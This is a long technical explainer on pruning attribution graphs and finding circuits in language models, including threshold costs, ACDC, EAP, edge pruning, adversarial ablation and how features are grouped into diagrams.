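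Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. This makes sense for the reader, because a missing node, like an error node, is an input with no explanation behind it. It also prevents pruning from improving the scores. If the software ignored the removed nodes and recalculated the shares, the graph pruned at 0.7 would have A as T's only input and the two tokens as A's only inputs. Both scores would be 1.00, even though the graph had lost two of its three features.

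| | Unpruned | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features left | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| Replacement | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The scores fall at each step, as they should. But a replacement score of 0.60 doesn't show that the missing part was the only one working against the answer, because a graph that had lost some minor supporting features could have the same score.

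On real prompts, the scores are well below 1 even without pruning. Ameisen and colleagues compared unpruned graphs for the 18-layer model on 260 prompts and found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT raised the scores more than any other change they made. For example, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoders score 0.78 and 0.37.

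Path length probably explains why the replacement scores differ so much while the completeness scores are nearly the same, since every extra step is another chance to hit an error node. In the Copenhagen analogy, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step avoids errors 80% of the time, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them about 60% of the time. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps avoids them about 40% of the time. Those figures are very close to the two replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. So a low replacement score for a per-layer graph doesn't necessarily mean that its features are worse.

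The newer CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base follows the same pattern. Zhuo and colleagues report a completeness of 0.902 but a replacement score of only 0.617. About 90% of the input to a typical important node is explained, but about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

The two scores need care when compared across papers because they can measure different things. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both for unpruned graphs of 300 conversations, where they measure the quality of the dictionary, not the effect of pruning. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which follows Neuronpedia's usage, the same names refer to the share that comes from features already sorted into groups, so an ungrouped feature lowers the score even if it is still in the graph.

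### What each threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues published scores at four thresholds for one real prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts remove many nodes with little loss of completeness. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node. The default setting is already past the range where cuts have little effect, and 30% of the weighted input to the visible nodes comes from something the reader can't see. These figures come from one short prompt about an acronym, though, and the curve could look quite different for a long or unusual one.

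Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The loss of about 20% they quote for pruning in general is in completeness.

Other researchers have mostly adopted the method, but not always its thresholds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, while the example code from Hanna and colleagues uses 80% and 95%. The *Probe Prompting* pipeline keeps 95% of influence by default, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. That is still far too many to read one by one, but its software then groups the features, so a large graph is less of a problem than it would be for a person working by hand.

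On long prompts, some of the cutting happens before the software applies any threshold. Longer text activates more features, and computing every edge becomes too slow or uses too much memory. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph outwards from the output, computing inputs only for the nodes that look most influential so far and treating the rest as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* similarly limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. In such cases, the 80% is measured on a graph that is already incomplete.

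### Signs, small contributions and inactive features

The pruning rule loses some information at any threshold. Most basically, it uses absolute values, so the sign of an effect plays no part in deciding which edges survive, although surviving edges can still carry a plus or minus sign in the final graph. A feature that suppresses an answer therefore gets no priority over features that duplicate each other's support for it, even though an auditor might care much more about the suppressing feature.

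Because pruning uses absolute values, nodes that act by suppression can survive it. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as a simple alternative. In the small example, B would then have no influence, and any threshold below 1 would remove it.

Ignoring signs also distorts the ranking when large inputs cancel. If a feature receives inputs of +50, −49 and +2, its net input is 3. The third input accounts for two-thirds of that, but its share in N is about 2%. The rule would keep the two large edges, which nearly cancel, and probably drop the third.

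The rule is also more likely to prune the parts of a mechanism when they are many and weak. In the "SG" graph, moving from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes that together hold about 15% of the total influence, an average of less than 0.1% each. The 27 nodes left at 0.7 average over 2% each. No single deletion looks important, but a mechanism spread over a hundred features could lose all of them. A better dictionary may make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues found that features tend to become more specific as the CLT grows, so a concept that one feature used to represent may be split among several, each with less influence and more likely to be pruned.

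Inactive features, like the "can't answer" features in the question about Michael Jordan, never enter the graph, so they have no influence to rank. Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding them by looking for features that are one ablation away from becoming active.

An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives some idea of how many features are that close. Li studied sparse autoencoders for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder scores every feature at each token and activates only the highest-scoring ones, in most cases the top 16 of 32,768. When Li set one active feature to zero, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases, depending on the autoencoder. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the change in activity, measured by squared size.

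A standard attribution graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it misses features that switch on or off. Li measured the error in its predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739. Adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and then reselecting the top 16 reduced the median error to 0.121.

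In another of Li's tests, however, the standard graph was better at predicting how the model's output would change on a subject-verb agreement task. The features that switch on and off imply a larger change in the model's activity than actually occurs, so some of the switching seems to come from the dictionary's strict limit of 16 active features. In a comparison dictionary without this limit, features switching on or off made up only 5% of the change. The Qwen CLT from Zhuo's team also has a fixed number of active features, so it may have the same problem, but Li didn't test CLTs or transcoders.

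### Simpler cut-offs and separate rankings

Several 2026 papers replace the cumulative threshold with a fixed one. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge below a set size and leaves human experts to work out the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons and keeps those whose contribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the output's score. Fixed thresholds are simple and fast, but they limit only the size of each loss, while a cumulative threshold limits the share of the total that is lost. With a fixed threshold, a thousand edges just under the limit could all be removed, and together they might outweigh everything that remains.

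*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, keeps the cumulative threshold but applies it to edges first. It then deletes any node that has no outgoing edges left. A node with many weak outgoing edges is therefore more likely to be deleted than one with the same total effect through a single strong edge.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the 10, 25 or 100 most influential features per token. They asked whether features that closely track a single neuron are common in graphs and got much the same answer at all three settings, so their conclusion is less likely to depend on an arbitrary threshold.

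Pruning the whole graph by a single ranking can also remove entire regions of it. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. They prune the connections between each pair of layers separately, so that layers with weak connections still appear. They rank edges by absolute size but keep the signs in the finished graph, and they drop any part with no connection to the target. Instead of the usual target, they use the difference between the model's scores for the wrong token and for a correct alternative, which removes whatever supports both tokens equally. For an auditor who wants to know why a model said one thing and not another, this difference is probably more relevant than influence averaged over all the likely outputs.

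### Measured losses in an image model

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) give the most detailed account of what pruning removes in *DifFRACT*. They study FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model that processes text and image data in two separate streams that interact through attention. Each of their graphs explains the input to one feature, not the finished image. They use the usual 80% and 98% thresholds but rank the two streams separately, because a shared ranking could remove a whole stream from some layers. They also never prune error nodes, so readers can distinguish transcoder error from what pruning removed.

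Mazur and colleagues measured 86 graphs, 51 for features in the image stream and 35 for features in the text stream. Pruning cut the average number of nodes from 888 to 337 for image features and from 1,007 to 473 for text features. The number of edges fell about tenfold. These reductions are much smaller than those Ameisen's team reported, partly because Mazur and colleagues had already merged the copies of each feature at different positions.

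Their test of loss uses the fact that the edges into a feature should add up to its total input, apart from a constant. On average, the edges missed this total by 7.9% before pruning and 12.4% afterwards for image features, and by 5.1% and 9.1% for text features. Mazur and colleagues also divided up the total input to show where it ends up:

| Average share of the target's input | Image features | Text features |
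|---|---|---|
| Visible features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Model inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Lost to a minimum edge size while building the graph | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Lost to pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

Most of the explanation missing for image features was already missing before pruning, because of the error nodes. For text features, pruning causes the largest single loss, though it is still small.

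The test is rather lenient, however, because it only covers edges that go straight into the target and misses anything lost further back. In the small example from earlier, removing C would leave the sum at T unchanged. Losses with opposite signs also cancel, so deleting a +3 and a −3 together would count as no loss. On some graphs the error fell after pruning, and Mazur and colleagues warn that this is an artefact of the measure and not a sign of a better explanation. But removing B alone would change the sum from 4 to 7, an error of 75%. The measure is therefore good at detecting the loss of one large suppressing feature that acts directly on the target, a loss that a reader could not identify from a replacement score of 0.60.

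### Choosing features that matter together

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, designed a pruning method specifically for CLTs. They fix the number of features in advance and choose them by comparing a prompt with an altered version of it. The score for feature f at token t is

S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa_f(t) · W_f^(s)) · g_s(t)

where Δa_f(t) is the difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts, W_f^(s) is the direction it writes at place s in the model, and g_s(t) is how strongly a small change at that place would affect the result. The sum over s covers all the layers that a CLT feature writes to. The method keeps the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

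This score shares a weakness with influence, since it rates each feature on its own. Two features might each have almost no effect alone but a large one together, for example if a later feature only becomes active when it gets input from both. Chen and colleagues measure this as

synergy(b, c) = effect of b and c together − effect of b alone − effect of c alone

Testing every pair of features would take far too long, so the method tests only features near the cut-off. It tests each one with eight of the features already chosen and moves it up the ranking if it works well with them.

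They then ran the replacement model with only the chosen features, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The table shows what share of the full model's preference for the right name remained, on average. This measure is a version of the faithfulness score for task circuits.

| Model and method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, basic score | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
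| Llama-3.2-1B, with synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, basic score | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Synergy helps when few features are kept. By another measure, the distance between the two models' output probabilities, 50 features chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen by the comparison methods. At 200 features the advantage disappears. The differences are also small compared with the variation between prompts, and the figure of 0.34 for Gemma has a standard deviation of 0.40.

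The low scores are more striking than the gap between methods. A graph of 50 features is about as much as a person can take in, and on this simple task it recovers roughly a third of the model's preference. The "SG" graph had a completeness of 0.70 with a similar number of nodes, but completeness measures how well a graph accounts for the inputs to the nodes it shows while the rest of the computation still runs, whereas Chen's test removes the rest.

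Chen and colleagues also tried choosing features by removing them one at a time and measuring the effect. This method was competitive at 50 features but hardly improved with more. They found that the CLTs were very robust to losing any single feature, so the tests gave little basis for ranking the weaker features.

A graph's readability is a poor guide to whether pruning kept the right parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares two ways of pruning graphs whose nodes are components of a model's weights. The stricter method looks for components that still give the right prediction when the discarded ones are set to values chosen to disrupt it. The other method skips this test and optimises only for the components needed for one prediction. Its graphs are much smaller and often look interpretable, but the researchers doubt that these graphs show the steps the model actually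 takes.

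## Searching for the smallest circuit that still performs the task

Methods for finding task circuits check whether the remaining nodes can produce the answer by themselves, which influence pruning never does. They keep a deletion only if it does little harm to the output. This ties the circuit closely to the model's behaviour, but the methods also favour any small set of parts that scores well, whether or not the model normally works that way.

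Most of this work follows a routine set out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The researcher picks a behaviour, some prompts that show it and a way to measure it. For example, GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the behaviour, such as the same sentence with 1501 as the first year. The researcher also decides how finely to divide the model. With attention heads and MLPs as the main units, the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges.

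Deleting an edge is a form of resampling in which the method replaces what the source sends to that one target with what it would have sent on the corrupted prompt. Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how close the output stays to the full model's. It is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Trying every subset of 32,000 edges is infeasible, so each method approximates the search.

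### Deleting edges one at a time

The method from Conmy and colleagues, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), works backwards from the output:

1. Start at the output node and delete one of its incoming edges on trial.
2. Run the remaining circuit on the prompts and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
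4. When no incoming edges are left to test, move back to the next node and repeat.

Like a fixed cut-off on an attribution graph, τ limits the harm from each deletion but not the total harm. The order in which ACDC tests deletions can also change the result, because it compares each one with the current circuit. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in one of their experiments.

On the task about war years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did badly when removed edges were given values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the exact circuit at any threshold when they were set to zero.

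### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which is slow on a small model and impractical on a large one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the slope of the task measure L:

effect of deleting edge e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

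The first factor is how much the edge's value would change, and the second is how sensitive L is to a small change in that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge. EAP then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k, so k acts as the threshold. A researcher who would rather set a performance target can use binary search to find the smallest k that reaches it, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes.

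A linear estimate is inaccurate when the true response is curved. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice the true size. EAP still matched the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of those circuits, which Syed and colleagues describe as imperfect. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the full model as its measure. Before any deletion, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

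A variant called EAP-IG measures the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values and averages the results. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), two points still gave an unfaithful circuit for the war years, while three or more worked well on all the tasks tested. The researchers used five, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's output well, but the scores were still inaccurate estimates of each edge's true effect. Good performance by the whole circuit therefore doesn't show that its edge scores are accurate.

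### Training a mask over the edges

ACDC and EAP both assess edges individually. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimised all of them together. They gave each edge a mask z between 0 and 1 and made the input to component i

Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the output of an earlier component j on the clean prompt and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted one. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, 0 deletes it, and values in between mix the two. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to keep the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or no.

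On a varied set of sentences like the one about John and Mary, edge pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. It also recovered the exact circuits of the two transformers built from known programs. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and matched the model's performance on a logic task with about 0.04% of them. That is still around 1,500 edges, far more than a person could take in from a diagram.

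| Method | Where the threshold enters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Largest rise in divergence allowed for one deletion | One run of the model per edge |
| EAP | Number of top-ranked edges to keep | Two forward passes and one backward |
| EAP-IG | Number of top-ranked edges to keep | About five times EAP |
| Edge pruning | Target share of deleted edges, then a cut-off for the masks | A training run |

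### How one of two routes disappears

Models often contain backups, and a search for the smallest circuit tends to remove them. In an invented example, two attention heads, A and B, each signal that the answer is "Mary". A later component C switches on if it gets the signal from either head, and the model answers "Mary" only if C is on. This is an OR gate. With each signal equal to 1, it can be written as

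C = min(1, A + B)

On the clean prompt, A and B are both 1, so C is 1. ACDC first tries deleting the edge from A, which sets A's signal to 0. C is still 1 because of B, so the output doesn't change and ACDC makes the deletion permanent. When ACDC then tries deleting the edge from B, C falls to 0 and the answer is lost, so it keeps that edge. The finished circuit shows only the route through B, but it would have shown only the route through A if ACDC had tested the edge from B first.

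EAP does worse because it measures both slopes with A + B equal to 2, where C has already reached its maximum and a small change in either signal has no effect. Both edges score zero, so the circuit may include neither. With a trained mask, the penalty on edges removes one of the two, and which one can depend on the masks' random starting values.

The missing route matters most to an auditor when somebody acts on the graph. If someone disables B in the full model to stop the behaviour, it will continue through A.

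*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recovers the missing edges by searching with both noising and denoising. The methods described so far use noising, which starts from the clean prompt and swaps in corrupted values. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and swaps in clean values. In the example, A and B then both start at 0 and C is off. Restoring either one alone switches C on, so each edge has a large effect and the search keeps both.

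Denoising has the opposite weakness. If C needs both signals (an AND gate), restoring only one changes nothing, and the search may discard an edge the behaviour needs. Noising finds both edges in this case, because removing either signal switches C off. In a third arrangement, called an ADDER, each signal contributes its own share and both searches find both edges.

| How A and B affect C | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising |
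|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | Both | One or neither |
| OR: either is enough | One or neither | Both |
| ADDER: each adds a share | Both | Both |

The combined method searches for one circuit that does well in both directions by minimising the sum of the two divergences. Readers can also compare the two separate circuits to identify what kind of gate an edge belongs to. For example, an edge that only denoising finds is part of an OR gate.

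Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with versions of ACDC, EAP and edge pruning. Removing the combined circuit from the model reduced performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, as it should if the combined circuit includes more of the backups. The gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. On the John and Mary task, 1,000-edge circuits found by edge pruning with noising alone differed from one another by about 90 more edges than the combined ones did. The OR gates mostly joined components that do the same job, as expected of backups.

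The labels are less reliable than the recovered edges. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising one, some of its extra ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so the researchers keep the two circuits the same size. They also acknowledge that other relationships, such as XOR, don't fit the scheme.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train the model so that its circuits are small to begin with. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. The nodes of these models' circuits are individual neurons and single channels of the attention heads and residual stream, which are much finer units than whole heads.

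The study used 20 simple custom tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers trained a mask over the nodes to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes, and fixed deleted nodes at their average over the training text. The circuit normally had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability.

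The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about untested inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a low task loss.

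Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a strict test with two requirements. First, if two values of a node mean the same thing under the explanation, replacing one with the other must not affect performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, giving it any value it takes on ordinary text must not hurt performance. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. In early experiments, the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which tests each discarded node at a single value.

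They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual internal states should hurt performance more often than help it, so the method is more likely to make a circuit look too large than too small. They also found that it gives more complete circuits than swapping values between paired prompts. In one task, each pair shares a variable name, so swapping leaves the name unchanged and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

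Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. The search for small circuits is easier to reuse, so its reliability matters more.

### A circuit for a task the model does not do

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two tasks. On a third, only some of the sparse models did, and the advantage was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but the researcher tested them and found several ways in which they didn't show what the models were doing.

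One test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, a prompt might be "when Rita" followed by an action and a comma, and the model should continue with "she", or with "he" after a male name. In the nonsense version, it should continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. No model would learn this from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the genuine behaviour was easier to find. But 30 nodes is still small, and a person who saw only the nonsense circuit's size and accuracy would have no reason to doubt it.

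Deleting parts of a network can greatly change what it does. Earlier studies achieved good image recognition by masking parts of networks with random weights. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find a combination whose deletion produces the desired output, so the resulting circuit may reflect the search more than the model.

A circuit for the genuine pronoun task also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit lacked the nodes that determine where this head attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still gave the right pronoun because the nodes the head copied from were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other words. An auditor reading this circuit would miss the step in which the model picks out the name.

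Pruning changed the roles of some nodes. In one circuit, a node activated negatively on female names, but in the full model it activated positively on male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, explains part of the problem. Suppose that ten nodes each push the stream 1 unit towards the right answer and that the stream's size is 20. After rescaling, their combined push is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit with only two of these nodes pushes by 2, but if deleting everything else shrinks the stream to 4, the rescaled push is 2/4 = 0.5, the same as before, even though the nodes supply only a fifth of the original push. When the researcher held the rescaling factors at their original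 values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

The last test used new inputs. The prompts followed the pattern "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation was "him" or "her" to match the first name. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

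The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to count as successful. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, which suggests that they had only the wrong rule, while others generalised properly. All 77 had passed the same test on the original prompts, so that test could not be used to predict which circuits would fail. Holding the rescaling factors fixed improved generalisation in a larger model but made it worse in a smaller one.

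These results don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and the researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have added around 100 nodes to the pronoun circuit. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and checked some circuits by using them to predict new failures. But their search has the same basic objective, and they also rescale the pruned model's final scores to correct its poor calibration, a step they are not sure is principled. They report that trained masks find much smaller circuits than ranking by gradients does, but the replication makes it less clear that this is an advantage.

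### Choosing the ablations to break the circuit

The usual test of a circuit switches off everything outside it at once. Suppose one discarded part raises the right answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged only because their effects cancel, but the search treats both as unimportant. Switching off the first alone would lower the score by 5.

The stricter pruning method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from the company Goodfire, deals with this by looking for the most damaging combination. Its nodes are small pieces of the model's weights, from both the attention and the MLP layers. Each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method runs the model with the piece at strength

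g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. An optimisation procedure, the adversary, adjusts r for the discarded pieces to make the prediction as bad as it can. The search then has to find importances that keep the prediction good anyway. In the example, the adversary would switch off the +5 part and leave the −5 part on, and the search would have to restore at least one of them.

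The researchers tested pruning with and without the adversary on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In "The princess lost her crown", the unpruned model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows the probability of "her" for each pruned graph under three ways of handling the discarded pieces.

| Method of pruning | Pieces kept | All others off | Others set at random | Others set by the adversary |
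|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The graph of six pieces is easy to read. One path carries gender information forward from "princess", and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. With everything else off, these six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. But the adversary needed only four steps of optimisation to reduce the probability of "her" to almost nothing, so pieces outside the graph clearly can affect the answer.

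Giving "her" a higher probability than the full model does is a warning sign but not a reliable test, since the 150-piece graph does so too when the rest of the model is turned off. Some overshoot is expected because the search maximizes the probability of "her" rather than matching the model's 0.586. The small graph is still partly right. Its six pieces are almost exactly the strongest ones in the large graph's two main paths, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But it leaves out whatever holds back the competing words.

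A second prompt shows how the omission could mislead an auditor. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain second-layer attention pieces from the full model cuts this to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the pruned graph and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. An auditor using this test would conclude that the pieces don't matter. When the adversary set the outside pieces instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

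Random settings are a poor substitute for adversarial ones because they rarely include the few combinations that do the most damage. A graph pruned against random ablations kept 14 pieces for the princess prompt, and the adversary again reduced the probability to under 0.0005.

The strict test also rules out explanations that amount to a lookup table. Without it, someone could invent a separate component for every training input, built to give the right output for that input and used nowhere else. Each explanation would be tiny and reproduce the output perfectly, but the collection would have no connection to how the model works. The strict test prevents this by requiring that the components for other inputs do no harm when they are switched on. If the test holds, an auditor can combine the parts found for two prompts and still get roughly the right output on both, which is not assured for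 circuits that work only when everything else is off.

The drawback is that the graph is 25 times as large. The researchers traced the two main paths through its 150 pieces and did not try to understand the rest. The graphs for two other prompts had 158 and 160 pieces, so this size seems typical of simple predictions, even in this very small model.

The adversary also needs limits, or it will break good circuits too. Models seem to contain many more mechanisms than they use on any one input, and the idle ones add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle parts affect some score, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that switches off all the negative ones leaves a total of +5. That could easily change the answer, and the search would then have to keep hundreds of parts that play no real role. During training, the researchers make the adversary use the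 same settings across a whole batch of text, so that it can't tune them to the noise on one input. When pruning for a single prompt, they let it control only the parts that were already important somewhere on that prompt, and they set the others at random.

How strong the adversary should be remains an open question. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25.3 after 160. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer, and suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people would realistically perform. That standard is sensible for editing a model but harder to apply in an audit, where nobody knows beforehand which combination of parts might matter.

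### What carries over to influence pruning

The Goodfire researchers believe their criticism applies wherever a search selects nodes by masking without an adversary, which covers much of the circuit literature. Influence pruning instead ranks nodes by their shares of activity in the full graph, without testing which deletions improve the answer. It therefore doesn't directly select for circuits that perform a nonsense task or exploit layer normalisation, whose factors the attribution graph holds fixed anyway.

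It also handles the two earlier examples better. In the OR gate, A and B each supply half of C's input, so both edges appear in the graph with equal strength. Influence is measured without regard to sign, so the +5 and −5 parts can't cancel and both rank highly.

But the edges don't show what kind of gate C is. If C needed both signals, A and B would still each supply half of its input, and the graph would look the same. An auditor couldn't tell whether disabling A would stop the behaviour or leave it intact. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes this limit in its own attribution graphs, including the ones pruned with the adversary. They record how strongly one node influenced another on a prompt, but not the rule by which the second responds to the first, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

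Ranking by influence can also leave the graph incomplete, because it can remove a mechanism made of many weak parts. Shortcuts like the toy network's lookup table can enter earlier, when the transcoder is trained.

The researcher who ran the replication expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because pruning an attribution graph doesn't directly target the task loss. But the researcher says someone should check this by looking for attribution graphs that lead to clearly wrong predictions about prompts the model hasn't yet seen.

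## Grouping features and drawing the final diagram

To turn a pruned graph into a finished diagram, someone chooses which features to show, sorts them into supernodes, and replaces the many edges between two supernodes with a single arrow. Researchers have measured how much fidelity is lost by pruning at several thresholds, but there are hardly any measurements of the loss from these last steps.

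### Why one concept needs several features

In the acronym diagram, the three "Digital" features went into one box because only the word's first letter mattered on that prompt. In other cases, there is no single feature to show. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

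A box labelled "say 'during'" can contain different features on different prompts. This makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism each time, even when the diagrams have identical labels.

People have no fixed rule for choosing the groups. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as somewhat subjective.

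Their diagram for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how loose a group can be. One box contains features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They included that feature because it shares the relevant role on this prompt, which is reasonable, but the label omits whatever else the feature responds to.

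### One arrow in place of many edges

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the arrow from a source group S to a target group T as a weighted average:

E(S → T) = [ Σ_{t∈T} x_t · ( Σ_{s∈S} N_ts ) ] / Σ_{t∈T} x_t

Here s and t are nodes in the source group and in T, and N_ts is the share of t's input that comes from s, as in the influence calculation. The weight x_t is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group. The inner sum adds up t's input from the source group, and the outer sum averages this over the members of T, weighted by x_t. A member that gets most of its input from other members gets little weight, because the arrow is meant to show what drives the group from outside.

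Suppose that T contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, while the second gets a quarter from outside and the rest from the first. Their values of x are 1 and 0.25, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 after division by the total. If S supplies half of the first feature's input and none of the second's, the arrow is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

In another graph, the two features have no connection to each other, so each has a weight of 0.5. If S supplies 0.4 of the input to both, the arrow is

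0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

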